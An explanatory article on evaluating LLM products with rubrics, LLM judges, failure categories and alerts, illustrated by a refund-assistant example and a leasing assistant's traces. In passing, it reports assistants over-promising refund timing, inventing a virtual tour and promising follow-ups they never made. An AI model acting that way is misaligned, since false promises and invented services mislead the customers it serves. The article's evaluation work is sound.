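# Rubrics for judging LLM outputs, and named failure categories for monitoring them

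## Rubrics, LLM judges and failure categories

A large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, answers in free text, and most requests have no single correct text for a computer to check the answer against. People who build on these models need another way to tell good output from bad, often thousands of times a day. A rubric is a written set of criteria for judging an output, often with points attached. Developers use rubrics to test a model before release, to reward it during training and to monitor it in use. A failure taxonomy is an organised list of the ways a system goes wrong, with rules for assigning each fault to a category. It is most useful once the system is in use, because an average score shows only that quality has dropped, while counts for each category show which kind of failure has become more common.

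Rubrics come from education, as Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of their use with LLMs. Failure categories come from a method in qualitative research called coding, in which researchers read cases one by one, write notes on them and group the notes into categories. Husain and Shankar (2025), who teach the evaluation of AI products, adapt this method to LLM failures in *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals*.

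### Three forms of rubric

Most of what follows uses an invented example. A customer tells an online shop that a kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund. Under the shop's policy, the customer gets a full refund in five working days and can keep the broken kettle. The shop's AI assistant apologises and confirms the refund, but it promises the money within two days and doesn't mention that the customer can keep the kettle.

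Under a holistic rubric, the judge gives one overall score. On a scale of 1 to 5, this reply might get a 3 for being helpful but containing an error. A correct but rude reply might also get a 3, so the score alone doesn't distinguish the two faults. Chen and colleagues consider the holistic form more a forerunner of the rubric than a true rubric, because it has no separate criteria.

An analytic rubric scores each dimension of quality separately. A reply might get 5 for tone, 2 for accuracy and 3 for completeness. A reviewer can see from these scores that accuracy is the weak point, but still has to read the reply to find out which fact was wrong.

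An atomic rubric consists of statements that are each either true or false of the reply, such as "the reply confirms a full refund" or "the reply promises payment sooner than the policy allows". Each of these atomic criteria tests only one thing. A bundled criterion joins several requirements with "all of" or "at least one of", which makes a verdict on it harder to interpret. For example, a "no" on "apologises and confirms the refund" doesn't show whether the reply lacked the apology, the confirmation or both. Most rubrics in current LLM research are analytic or atomic, and practitioners disagree about when a yes/no verdict is better than a graded one.

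### From criteria to a score

With points attached, the atomic rubric for the kettle reply could look like this.

| Criterion | Points | Met? | Counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirms a full refund | +5 | yes | +5 |
| Tells the customer to keep the kettle | +3 | no | 0 |
| Apologises for the damage | +2 | yes | +2 |
| Promises payment sooner than the policy allows | −4 | yes | −4 |

The usual score is the sum of the points for the criteria met, divided by the maximum points available:

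score = (5 + 2 − 4) / (5 + 3 + 2) = 0.3

The score is the points a reply earns, with penalties counted as negative points, divided by the total positive points available. A reply that meets every positive criterion and incurs no penalties therefore scores 1. If the penalties outweigh the positive points earned, the scoring program raises the negative score to 0. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes the same steps for HealthBench, OpenAI's medical test set, in which each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points. A rubric with only penalties would have a denominator of zero. In that case, Rao and Callison-Burch's open-source scoring software, described in *Autorubric* (2026), starts the score at 1 and subtracts in proportion to the penalties incurred.

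When a criterion describes a fault, a verdict of "met" counts against the reply, which is easy to get wrong when writing instructions for a judge. The floor at zero also hides differences among bad replies. A reply that did nothing for the customer would score 0, the same as one that did nothing and also made a false promise.

### What an LLM judge receives and returns

An LLM judge is a language model that applies a rubric to another model's output. In Autorubric, the judge receives its instructions, one criterion, a note on whether the criterion describes something desirable or undesirable, and the output. It returns one of three verdicts (met, unmet, or cannot assess) with an explanation of one or two sentences that cites words from the output. Ordinary software then adds up the results. Each criterion gets a separate call, so that one quality of a reply, such as a charming apology, is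 less likely to affect the verdict on another, such as whether it gives the payment date. With four criteria, each reply requires four calls, or twelve if there are three judges.

The judge can only check what it is given. To check the two-day promise, it needs the shop's policy as well as the reply. For assistants that work in several steps, it may need the whole trace, which is the record of one run: inputs, model outputs, calls to outside tools and their results. Husain and Shankar (2025) warn in *Frequently Asked Questions (And Answers) About AI Evals* that software vendors define "trace" differently. Anthropic, which makes Claude, uses "trace", "transcript" and "trajectory" interchangeably.

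The explanations help people audit the verdicts, but Rao and Callison-Burch caution that an LLM's explanation is a rationalisation after the fact. It may not describe how the model reached the verdict.

Some judges instead compare two outputs and pick the better one. This pairwise comparison helps when choosing between two versions of a prompt, but it is of little use for counting failures, because the better output can still contain the wrong date.

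### How far to trust the judge

An LLM judge's verdicts deserve no special trust until the judge has been tested on outputs that people have already labelled. The test produces two figures. If a failure counts as the "positive" case, the true-positive rate is the share of real failures that the judge flags, and the true-negative rate is the share of sound outputs that it passes.

Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is a poor measure of a judge when failures are rare. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, compares two judges on 1,000 labelled outputs, 83 of which broke a safety rule. The first judge caught 63 of the 83 and correctly passed 784 of the other 917, for a true-positive rate of 76% and a true-negative rate of 85%. The second caught only 47 but raised fewer false alarms, for a true-positive rate of 57% and a true-negative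 rate of 92%. The second judge has the higher accuracy, 90% to 85%, even though it missed over two-fifths of the violations. A judge that flagged nothing would have scored 91.7%, higher than either.

These errors also distort any failure rate that the judge measures. If the true rate is *x*, the measured rate is

measured rate = (true-positive rate × *x*) + (1 − true-negative rate) × (1 − *x*)

The first judge flagged 196 outputs, more than twice the real number, because 133 of those it flagged were sound. Judges measure changes in the rate more accurately than the rate itself. When *x* rises, the measured rate rises by a fraction of that amount. The fraction is the true-positive rate plus the true-negative rate minus 1, which is 0.61 for the first judge and 0.49 for the second, so a real rise of ten percentage points would show up as about six points with the first and five with the second.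 Collot and colleagues therefore recommend choosing judges by the average of their true-positive and true-negative rates, which ranks them in the same order as this fraction. The argument is about comparing models, but it also applies to comparing one system's results from week to week, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. Those rates may change if users start asking different questions.

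All of this takes the human labels as correct, and people disagree too. Kappa measures the agreement between two raters, corrected for the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two people read the same 100 traces and each marks 10 as failures, with 6 traces on both lists. Each person then has 4 failures that the other passed, and both passed the remaining 86. They agree on 6 + 86 = 92 traces, or 92%. If each had picked 10 traces at random, the probability that both marked a given trace as a failure would be 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and the probability that both passed it would be 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so chance alone would produce 82% agreement. Kappa is (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.56. That counts as "moderate" on a widely used scale, though the scale's cut-offs are only convention. The overlap between the two lists is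 more telling than kappa, and the 92% figure hides it. Of the 14 traces that at least one person marked as failures, only 6 were marked by both.

Kappa also exposes a judge that flags nothing. In an example from *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), where 10% of outputs are positive, such a judge has 90% accuracy but a kappa of 0. However, other things being equal, kappa is the same whether a judge misses ten failures or raises ten false alarms, so it cannot replace the two rates. Collot and colleagues reject kappa for choosing judges because it changes with how rare failures are, and because it measures consistency between raters when the aim is to match the truth. That seems right when settled labels exist, but kappa is the natural measure when two people are still working out what counts as a failure, because there is no settled truth to match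 yet.

Kappa is best computed separately for each criterion. Rao and Callison-Burch describe a rubric with one easy, common criterion (kappa 0.9) and one hard, rare criterion (kappa 0.2). Pooling all the verdicts gives a kappa near 0.85, which hides the low agreement on the rare criterion, and rare criteria are often the ones that matter when monitoring failures.

### Symptoms, causes and layers

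A failure category is a named and defined way in which a system goes wrong; some papers call it a "failure mode". One category could be "wrong refund period", with a definition that settles borderline cases, such as a reply that says "a few days". Husain and Shankar recommend that a team find its categories by reading traces. In *Automating Error Analysis*, Husain (2026) calls writing the rubric before looking at any data a common mistake. Researchers have built much larger taxonomies for general use. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) draws on 397 failure records from the literature and 1,196 episodes from the code-sharing site GitHub, and sorts them by type and by who or what was responsible.

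That extra sorting is necessary because a category usually describes a symptom that the user or the judge can see, not the root cause that produced it. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter of the company's handbook on running large services, defines a root cause as a defect whose repair gives confidence that the same event will not happen again in the same way. One incident can have several root causes. Whether a problem is a symptom or a cause also depends on who is investigating it. For the engineers of a slow website, a slow database is the cause, but the database's engineers treat it as a symptom they have to explain.

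With an LLM the causes can lie in at least seven layers, and the same two-day promise could come from any of them.

| Layer | A possible cause of the wrong promise | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Training rewarded reassuring answers, and the model learned to over-promise | Retrain, or go back to an earlier model |
| Serving infrastructure: the machines and software that run the model | A faulty server corrupts some of the text | Fix or withdraw the server |
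| Retrieved context: documents fetched for the request | The search returns last year's policy | Delete the old page |
| Tools: outside programs that the model can call | The refund system reports the wrong payment date | Correct the refund system |
| Harness: the software that manages the model's context, tools, memory and settings | It cuts the policy out of a long conversation to save space | Change what it cuts |
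| Settings, such as how long the model may reason | A lower limit leads the model to answer without checking the policy | Restore the limit |
| Prompt, including the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions | The instructions still say "two days" | Correct the sentence |

Only the last row calls for a better prompt. In the other six cases, rewriting the prompt may hide the error for a while without fixing its cause. For example, adding "always state five working days" leaves the old policy page in place, where it can make later answers wrong.

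*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) argues that teams that don't classify failures waste effort on symptoms, and it pairs each failure type with a remedy: retries for tool errors, grounding in sources for invented facts, and hard limits for endless loops. It also pairs reasoning errors with changes to the prompt, which is hasty because a setting or a damaged context can also make a model reason badly, and the trace may look the same whatever the cause.

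*Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) sorts the failures of AI agents, systems that act over many steps, by whether they appear in reasoning, in the control of the steps or in the actions themselves. It notes that a single bad step can set off a chain of failures that ends in the symptoms people see. For example, if a refund tool fails and the model fills the gap with a made-up date, the judge may record an invented fact rather than the tool failure. This is why Husain and Shankar advise beginners to note the first failure in a trace.

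### From a category to an alert

An alert is an automatic notice that a monitored rate has crossed a threshold. Ordinary alerts on crashes and slow responses would miss the kettle reply, which arrived promptly and without a technical error. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) studies similar silent failures in an AI agent system in daily use. No detector flagged these failures, and people discovered them hours to months later.

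To catch such a failure, a team has to define the category "wrong refund period" and write a criterion that detects it: "the reply states a refund period other than the one in the current policy". An LLM judge applies the criterion to, say, 1,000 replies a day, and software tracks the share it flags. When the share crosses a threshold, an alert naming the category goes to someone who can fix the fault.

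The category needs its own rate because the average rubric score can hide a large rise in failures. Suppose the judge has a true-positive rate of 90% and a true-negative rate of 98%, and the true share of wrong refund periods rises from 2% to 6%. The measured share then rises from 3.8% to 7.3%. A threshold of 5% would catch that, but one much closer to 3.8% would cause false alarms, since chance alone moves the measured share by about 0.6 of a percentage point from one day to the next. In the average rubric score, the same rise would look like noise, because four more replies in every hundred would lose 4 points out of 10, which lowers the average by at most 0.016 on a scale of 0 to 1.

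Choosing who should receive an alert is hard because the failure category describes only the symptom, and the fix depends on which layer caused it. Google advises spending much more effort on catching symptoms than causes, and avoids monitoring systems designed to detect causes automatically. By the same reasoning, the alert should state what is wrong, include a few of the flagged traces, and go to someone who can read them and find the layer responsible. If the traces show last year's policy page, the fix belongs to whoever maintains the shop's help pages, and the engineers who maintain the prompt don't need to change it. The tests of a good alert in O'Reilly's *Reduce toil through better alerting* include whether it reached the correct person or an adjacent team, whether its description was specific, and whether anyone did more than acknowledge it.

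Too many alerts can cause a team to miss the important ones. Engineers on Bigtable, a Google storage system, received so many that they often missed the few problems that affected users. They turned off email alerts and temporarily relaxed their performance target, which gave them time to fix the underlying faults. A team with thirty failure categories can track them all, but will probably want alerts for only a few.

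## A leasing assistant: failure categories drawn from real conversations

Nurture Boss is an AI assistant for companies that let apartments. It answers prospective tenants and residents by text message, phone, email and web chat, looks up vacant apartments and books tours. In 2025 Hamel Husain, who had worked with the company, used its anonymised traces to show how a team can find its own failure categories. He and Shreya Shankar demonstrated the method, which they call error analysis, in *Why AI evals are the hottest new skill for product builders* (2025), an episode of Lenny's Podcast, and in *How to Master AI Evals*, another recorded session on the same product. Someone who knows the business applies the qualitative coding method from the previous section to the traces, then counts the notes in each category. The team writes a rubric for a judge only after these steps.

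### Reading the traces

The reader starts with about 100 traces. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Building eval systems that improve your AI product*, advise beginners to pick them at random. The reader writes a free-form note on anything that went wrong in each trace, a step social scientists call open coding. It is part of grounded theory, a way of building a theory from data when no existing theory fits. *Grounded Theory*, an online lesson, credits the method's stages to Strauss and Corbin.

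In one trace, a prospective tenant asked for a one-bedroom apartment with a study. The assistant looked up the vacancies and offered one-bedrooms without a study. The prospective tenant asked to be told when one with a study became available, the assistant replied that it had no specific information, and the conversation ended. Husain marked this as a failure because property managers use the product to win tenants, and the assistant had let a prospective one leave. Many readers would accept the reply, since the assistant checked the vacancies and reported what it found.

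The table shows his note on that trace and on six other problems, with the category that each one fits in his final list.

| What happened | Husain's note | Category |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant had no news of apartments with a study and left it at that | "Should have handed off to a human" | Human handoff or transfer |
| A customer spread one thought over several texts, and the assistant couldn't follow | "conversation flow is janky because of text message" | Conversational flow |
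| The assistant transferred a resident without a word of warning | "Did not confirm call transfer with user" | Human handoff or transfer |
| The assistant offered a virtual tour, which the property doesn't have | "offered virtual tour" | Tour scheduling, loosely |
| A customer asked to move a tour, and the assistant booked a second one | "we don't do rescheduling" | Tour scheduling and rescheduling |
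| The assistant promised to look into a bathroom and never did | "told user that it would check on bathrooms, but didn't do it" | Follow-up promises not kept |
| A text message arrived full of asterisks and square brackets | "rendered markdown in a text message" | Formatting |

None of these notes gives a cause. In their current guide, *AI Evals*, Husain and Shankar advise waiting to look for causes until the team has decided which problems to fix, because readers then get through more traces and write better notes. They also want readers to record problems that aren't the model's fault, such as a missing feature. A note should be detailed enough for a new employee to understand, rather than just "janky", because whoever sorts the notes later may have nothing else to work from.

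On the podcast, Husain notes only the first error in each trace. In the second session he sometimes notes two or three, which the written method also allows when the failures are independent. An experienced reader takes about 30 seconds per trace. Husain found about 40 errors in 100 traces.

The reader stops when new traces no longer reveal new kinds of failure or change the existing ones. Qualitative researchers call this point theoretical saturation. Shankar says on the podcast that people with some practice may reach it after 60, 40 or even 15 traces.

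### Sorting and counting

Grouping the notes is called axial coding in the same research tradition. For a first draft, Husain gave Claude a file of his notes and asked for five or six categories. Claude's suggestions included "capability limitations", "misrepresentation", "process and protocol violations" and "human handoff issues". Husain found several of them too broad to act on. Shankar tests a category by asking whether another person could label traces with it. She could not tell what "temporal issues" covered, for example, but "date formatting error" would be clear enough.

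Husain then wrote his own list of five categories: tour scheduling and rescheduling, human handoff or transfer, formatting, conversational flow, and follow-up promises not kept. A model built into his spreadsheet assigned each note to a category, and he went back and forth between notes and categories until he was reasonably happy. Shankar adds a "none of the above" option at this stage, which Husain admits he should have included. That option would have suited the virtual tour, which fits "tour scheduling" only because no category exists for services that the assistant invents.

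The last step is to count the errors in each category. The one count Husain gives on the podcast is 17 conversational flow issues. If these come from the same 40 or so errors, they make up about two-fifths of the total. In an earlier account of the work, *A Field Guide to Rapidly Improving AI Products* (Husain, 2025), conversational flow, handoffs and rescheduling together made up more than 60% of all problems.

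A category's count depends partly on how broadly the team defines it. Husain's conversational flow category covers both customers who split their texts and unclear replies, which need different fixes. If he had split it in two, handoffs might have ranked first. He suggests subcategories for this reason, and he would also put a rarer failure first if it did more harm. Counts also depend on how the team handles failures that fit more than one category. Product Growth's *How to Do AI Evals Step-by-Step with Real Production Data*, a written summary of the second session, files the forgotten bathroom under handoffs, although Husain's list has a category for broken promises. Without a written rule for such cases, two people can get different counts from the same notes.

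### What the prompt never asked for

Before building a judge, the team should check whether the system prompt includes an instruction for the missing behaviour. If it doesn't, the problem is a failure of specification. If it does and the model still gets some cases wrong, the problem is a failure of generalisation. Both can produce the same symptom, so someone has to read the system prompt to tell them apart.

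The team can fix a failure of specification by editing the prompt. If nobody told the assistant that text messages can't show bold type, the team can add that instruction. It may still want a few lines of code that check outgoing texts for asterisks, because they take little effort to write. A failure of generalisation is harder to fix, since the prompt already contains the instruction and stronger wording may not help. The team has to try changes and measure the failure rate after each one, which makes an LLM judge worth building. Shankar says she usually ends up with four to seven judges for a product, because editing the prompt fixes many of the other failures.

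Some of the Nurture Boss failures fit neither description. The assistant booked a second tour because the platform had no way to move the first. No instruction can add that function, though one could make the assistant say that it can't reschedule. Husain called the split text messages a technical problem. The software could wait a few seconds and join the fragments before passing them to the model. Under the seven layers in the previous section, these are faults in the tools and the harness. A team that sorted every failure into "prompt never asked" or "model didn't obey" would send them to the wrong person.

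The assistant also mishandled dates. A customer asked for a tour "tomorrow", and the assistant confirmed it for 22 January. The customer had to point out that it was already the 22nd. An assistant that doesn't know today's date will make this mistake however carefully the prompt describes booking, so the fix is to supply the date. Husain reports that the assistant failed 66% of the time on requests such as a tour "two weeks from now". The company sorted these failures into types, built tests for them and raised the success rate from 33% to 95%. Husain doesn't say how many conversations either figure is based on, or whether the 95% comes from new conversations or from the tests the team had been working to pass.

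### A judge for missed handoffs

Husain chose handoffs for his LLM judge because deciding whether to involve a person takes judgment, and he wasn't sure how to fix the problem. The category includes failing to transfer a customer and transferring one clumsily, as the assistant did with the resident. *How do I evaluate sessions with human handoffs?* (2025) adds handoffs that come too early and those that leave the staff member without context. A judge works best on one narrow question, so the version here covers only missed handoffs.

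Husain's prompt listed seven conditions for a failure and some cases that don't count as one, and asked for "true" or "false". He left out examples to keep the demonstration simple. A complete judge, with the conditions he names aloud and added examples, could look like this.

| Part | Text given to the judge |
|---|---|
| Task | Read the whole trace, including tool results. Decide whether the assistant missed a handoff to staff. |
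| Definition | A missed handoff is a conversation in which one of the conditions below arose and the assistant neither transferred the customer nor arranged for staff to follow up. |
| Conditions | (a) The customer asked for a person. (b) Company policy requires a transfer. (c) A resident raised a sensitive matter, such as a billing dispute or a legal issue. (d) The tools could not supply information that the customer needed. (e) The customer wanted to visit the same day. |
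| Fail | At least one condition arose and no handoff followed. |
| Pass | No condition arose, or the assistant handed over when one did. A satisfied customer does not excuse a missed handoff under (b), (c) or (e). |
| Outside this judge | Transfers that were abrupt, too early or without context. |
| Example of a fail | The customer asks to hear when an apartment with a study is free. The assistant replies that it has no information and stops. Condition (d). |
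| Example of a pass | The customer asks about parking. The assistant finds the answer in the property's records, and the customer thanks it. |
| Output | "True" for a missed handoff, with the letter of the condition, or "false". |

The sentence about satisfied customers removes a conflict found in Product Growth's version of the judge, which passes any conversation in which the assistant resolved the issue but fails the assistant for trying to handle a billing dispute. If the assistant settles a dispute and the resident leaves happy, both rules apply, and that version doesn't specify which takes priority.

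The letter in the output is another addition. The definition bundles five conditions into one criterion, so the letter records which one arose. This matters because an ignored request to speak to a person and a gap in the data need different fixes. Husain and Shankar prefer a plain yes or no, mainly because nobody knows what an average of 3.7 on a five-point scale means. The verdict is still binary with the letter added.

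### Testing the judge and putting it to work

The judge now needs a test against human labels. Husain did this in his spreadsheet, with his own verdict in one column and the judge's in the next, and a small table that counted the two kinds of disagreement. Shankar advises revising the judge's prompt until both kinds are rare. Product Growth suggests true-positive and true-negative rates above 80%, and ideally above 90%. (In their written guide, Husain and Shankar treat a pass as the "positive" case, which swaps the names of the two rates.)

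If a team keeps revising the judge's prompt against the same labels, the judge will match those labels but do poorly on other traces. *AI Evals* therefore recommends splitting 100 to 200 labelled traces for each category into three groups. The team uses 10% to 20% as examples in the judge's prompt and 40% to 45% to revise it, and keeps the rest for one final test. With 200 traces, that could mean 40 for examples, 80 for revision and 80 for the test.

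The two larger groups have 80 traces each. If half of those should be failures, the team needs at least 80 missed handoffs. At a failure rate of 8%, it would have to read about 1,000 random traces to find them, so it will want to search for likely cases instead. The team shouldn't rely on a draft of the judge for that search, because the draft would find the failures it can already detect, and the final test would then overstate how many the judge catches.

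Suppose the finished judge flags 36 of the 40 failures in the final test and wrongly flags 3 of the 40 sound traces. Its true-positive rate is 90% and its true-negative rate is 92.5%. Shankar suggests running such a judge on a sample of, say, 1,000 real traces every day. If it flags 140 of them, the measured failure rate is 14%, but many of those flags will be false alarms. Turning round the formula from the previous section gives an estimate of the true rate:

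true rate = (measured rate + true-negative rate − 1) / (true-positive rate + true-negative rate − 1)

With these figures, the true rate is (0.14 + 0.925 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.925 − 1), or about 8%. But if the judge had wrongly flagged five of the 40 sound traces instead of three, the same 140 flags would give a true rate of about 2%. So when a failure is rare, labeling more sound traces reduces the uncertainty in the estimate more than labeling more failures does.

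A team can set an alert based on the judge's daily count. It can also turn traces with known failures into tests and rerun them whenever it changes the assistant. The flagged traces are more cases to study, and the team can compare two versions of the prompt by their failure rates. Shankar, who builds data-processing tools, runs her own judges about once a week. Every few weeks an odd score leads her to a new group of users or a new type of contract, and she has to rethink what a good result looks like.

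### Why the rubric comes after the reading

Husain and Shankar advise against writing the rubric before reading the traces, although it would be quicker, because reviewers who concentrate on a list of items tend to overlook whatever isn't on it. Their example is a support assistant that passes refund requests to a person, as company policy requires. A reviewer might notice how frustrating this process is for customers only after reading a few of the conversations.

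The research behind this advice is *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), by Shankar and colleagues. On the podcast, Shankar says her team began studying developers who were writing LLM judges or checking model outputs in late 2023. The developers' opinions of good and bad changed as they reviewed more outputs. After about ten, they thought of failures they would never have imagined at the start, although they had built many such systems before. The paper calls this criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but, in a passage Husain quotes, "the process of grading outputs helps them to define that very criteria".

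Husain has since described a similar case at Honeycomb, a software company, where Phillip Carter was evaluating a feature that writes database queries. Carter read an LLM's reasoning and realised he had been judging some borderline cases inconsistently. His problem was slightly different from that of Shankar's developers, who were discovering new standards rather than applying an existing one unevenly. Husain and Shankar's later evidence comes mostly from consulting and teaching. It shows that criteria drift happens in practice, but not how much of a typical rubric it changes.

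Both problems affect the labels used to test a judge. If the reader's standard shifted around trace 40, the first 39 labels follow an older rule, and the judge will seem to make mistakes when it applies the newer one. The reader should recheck the early traces before using them in a test. *Standout Ideas from Lesson 3 and Chapter 4 of the Course Reader* (2025), a set of notes on Husain and Shankar's course, describes a similar process in which people revise the rubric while labelling real data, then use it as the judge's instructions.

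The advice doesn't apply to requirements a team already knows. A letting company knows before it reads any traces that legal disputes must go to staff, and it should write that down without waiting for a bad example. Shankar still wants teams to write down what a product should do before they build it, but she expects the document to change once they see how the product behaves.

### One reader and a hundred traces

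Husain and Shankar recommend that small and medium-sized companies put one trusted expert, whom Husain calls the "benevolent dictator", in charge of the notes and labels. They think a committee makes the work so slow that teams give it up. At Nurture Boss the expert could be Jacob Carter, who was founder, engineer and product manager at once.

One person's categories may be idiosyncratic, and to some extent they should be, because the trace about the study is a failure only by the standards of a business that wants to keep its leads. But a single reader can also misread a trace. In the second session, the trace about the bathroom contained a misspelled message, and Husain and his host had to work out whether the customer wanted the bathroom connected to the bedroom. A judge tested only against one person's labels will inherit such errors, and they won't lower its measured true-positive rate.

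Husain and Shankar recommend that larger organisations use several annotators and measure their agreement. A small company could do this on a smaller scale by having a second person label 50 of the traces. Where that person and the expert disagree, they will usually find a rule that the expert never wrote down.

The small sample is a more serious weakness. If a failure occurs in 1% of conversations, there is a 37% chance (0.99^100) that 100 random traces contain no example of it. For a failure that occurs once in 1,000 conversations, the chance is 90%, yet an assistant with 1,000 conversations a day would make that mistake about once a day. The company can tolerate a double-booked tour that often, but it may not be able to tolerate the assistant giving a tenant wrong legal information.

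A team can reach saturation and still miss rare failures. A failure that affects one conversation in 20 has a 36% chance of not appearing in 20 traces in a row, so a reader who stops after seeing nothing new for that long may stop too early. Error analysis is good at finding common failures. For rare ones, Husain and Shankar suggest other ways to choose traces, such as looking for user complaints, unusually long conversations and high numbers of tool calls. *AI Evals* also recommends writing queries designed to make the assistant break its rules. A team can use traces chosen in these ways to find categories, but not to estimate how common a failure is.

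### How much a model can do

*What parts of evals can be automated with LLMs?* (2025), from Husain and Shankar's collection of answers to students, recommends that a person read the first 30 to 50 traces and write notes on them, then let a model propose groupings. It warns against letting a model write the first notes, approve the categories or label the data for testing a judge. A month later, Lenny Rachitsky, the podcast's host, asked Shankar whether an agent with enough context might one day write the notes. "Oh, no," she replied, and said she was willing to bet that ChatGPT would approve the trace with the virtual tour, because it hadn't been told that the property had none.

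When Husain tried ChatGPT on the bathroom trace in the second session, it flagged the assistant for ignoring the customer's request about the bathroom. It also flagged the assistant for listing only three apartments, which Husain thought was fine for a text message. A lack of context explains both this second criticism and Shankar's bet, but a team can supply much of that context by giving the model its product documents, so the argument from context is weaker than it seemed in 2025.

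Research on automated coding suggests that people and models find different things. *Processes Matter*, a study from Northwestern University, compared five machine approaches with four human coders on online chat messages and found that their strengths could complement each other. Atla's *What works (and what doesn't) when automating error analysis* reports that sorting a large number of notes in a single prompt produced vague categories, much like Claude's "capability limitations". Atla got more specific categories by turning each note into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and grouping the notes whose numbers were close. Atla sells tools for this work, but its finding about the single prompt matches Husain's experience.

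By 2026 Husain and Shankar had given more of this work to coding agents. *Evals Skills for Coding Agents* (Husain and Shankar, 2026) presents their set of instructions for these agents as a way to avoid common mistakes. One set of steps, called Error Discovery, has the agent build a page for reading traces and choose a varied sample. As Husain described in June, while the person writes notes, the agent updates the list of categories, checks earlier traces for each new pattern and uses the labels so far to pick what the person should read next. The person still annotates at least the first 30 traces alone. After that, the agent searches the remaining traces for similar failures, and the person accepts or rejects each suggestion. Husain and Shankar still recommend a pool of about 100 traces, but nobody has to read all of them in order.

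The reason for starting by hand has also changed. In *AI Evals*, Husain and Shankar write that an agent's early guesses can bias the person reading the conversations, who may then miss failures that take product knowledge to spot. This would be a concern even with a very capable model, because it is about the person's judgment. The argument is plausible, but they cite no experiment comparing readers who saw suggestions first with readers who didn't, and the figure of 30 is a rule of thumb.

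In September 2026 Husain and a colleague, Isaac Flath, tested a more automated approach on traces from an apartment leasing assistant. They used an Anthropic plugin for Claude Code, the company's coding agent, that builds judges. Husain (2026), in *Claude's new auto eval tool*, reports that it found problems with handoffs, formatting and voice calls, and that no other tool had done so well at finding failures in a single pass. But it asked them to choose a failure to measure before they had read any conversations, and recommended the rules for transferring calls, so they couldn't know whether transfers were a common or serious problem. The judge it wrote combined four checks into one verdict, although ordinary code could have handled three of them. Husain decided not to use the plugin for now. The plugin's author has since told him that he will revise it.

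## Autorubric: from a written rubric to a score

A written rubric doesn't specify which labels the judge can give, how many criteria it sees at once, whether it gets examples to imitate, or how many judges vote. Each choice guards against a particular error and can change a reply's score. Autorubric, the open-source software by Rao and Callison-Burch, turns these choices into explicit settings, and their paper tests several of them.

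The Autorubric paper uses three data sets. RiceChem contains 1,240 student answers to four college chemistry questions, which teaching assistants marked against 27 yes/no criteria. A language model wrote both the 100 chatbot conversations in CHARM-100 and their reference labels for six criteria, so a judge's "accuracy" on this data set is its agreement with another model. ResearcherBench has 931 yes/no criteria for reports by AI research agents. It includes no human verdicts, so it can only be used to measure how much two judges agree.

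### Which labels the judge can choose

Autorubric supports three kinds of label. Yes/no labels record whether something is true of the reply. Ordered labels form a scale, such as "rude", "neutral" and "warm". Unordered labels are categories, such as "wrong date", "wrong amount" and "no error". The developer gives each label a value between 0 and 1, and two labels can share a value. In CHARM-100, "too brief" and "too verbose" both have the value 0.

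Google's Gemini-3-Flash, as the judge, matched the CHARM-100 labels as follows.

| Criterion | Labels | Exact match | Within one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | yes/no | 87% | – |
| Response length | 3, unordered | 81% | – |
| Naturalness | 4, ordered | 58% | 93% |
| Satisfaction | 4, ordered | 42% | 85% |
| Specificity | 4, ordered | 40% | 86% |
| Helpfulness | 4, ordered | 38% | 85% |

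The judge was usually close on the ordered scales, but it avoided the middle grades. It gave "very satisfied" to 27 of the 28 conversations labelled "somewhat satisfied", and graded none of the 28 correctly. The two highest exact-match figures overstate the judge's skill, because always answering "accurate" would have scored 72% and always answering "just right" for length would have scored 66%. The judge recognised only 2 of the 14 replies that were too long. There was only one yes/no criterion and one unordered criterion, so the effect of the label type can't be separated from the difficulty of the topic.

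A judge can also answer "cannot assess", so it doesn't have to guess when the evidence is missing. The team then has to decide how to score that answer. In the kettle example, suppose the saved reply breaks off early and the judge can't tell whether it mentioned keeping the kettle. By default, Autorubric removes the criterion from both the numerator and the denominator, and the score becomes (5 + 2 − 4) / (5 + 2), or 0.43. If the team counts the answer as "unmet", the score stays at 0.3. A judge that abstains too readily can therefore raise scores by shrinking the denominator. On CHARM-100's specificity criterion, the judge answered "not applicable" 16 times, and the reference labels agreed with it only 6 times.

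### Yes/no or graded

Husain and Shankar argue for yes/no labels in *Why do you recommend binary (pass/fail) evaluations instead of 1-5 ratings* (2025), an entry in their AI Evals FAQ. They say people disagree about the difference between a 3 and a 4, and often choose a middle grade to avoid a hard decision. Graded labels also take longer to assign, and a team needs more of them to detect a change. The point about middle grades applies to human graders. Gemini-3-Flash tended to avoid middle grades on CHARM-100, but its grades were no easier to interpret.

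Those who prefer grades reply that a scale works if it describes each level. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend describing observable behaviour, such as "cites at least three peer-reviewed sources" instead of "demonstrates excellent research". CHARM-100's grades don't meet this standard, because "somewhat satisfied" doesn't describe anything a judge could look for. The poor results are evidence against vague scales, but they don't show how well a judge would do with a scale that describes each level.

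In *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, Cole (2026) explains what a yes/no label can lose by treating it as a hidden score compared with a cutoff. Suppose replies pass at 60, and two replies score 45 and 70. A change to the assistant then puts every score 1.5 times as far from the cutoff, so the two replies score 37.5 and 75. The labels are still "fail" and "pass", although the bad reply has become worse. If the judge also had a "partly met" grade starting at 40, the bad reply would drop from "partly met" to "not met", and the team would see the change.

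Cole applied 14 such stretches to a statistical model of one judge's scores on mathematics and science problems. None could be detected from the yes/no verdicts. With three grades and 1,024 outputs, a test given both distributions in advance detected each stretch at least 96.5% of the time. But Cole constructed these changes, and searches of real outputs found no perfectly hidden ones. Extra grades also can't expose a flattering style that raises the score on every criterion as a real improvement would.

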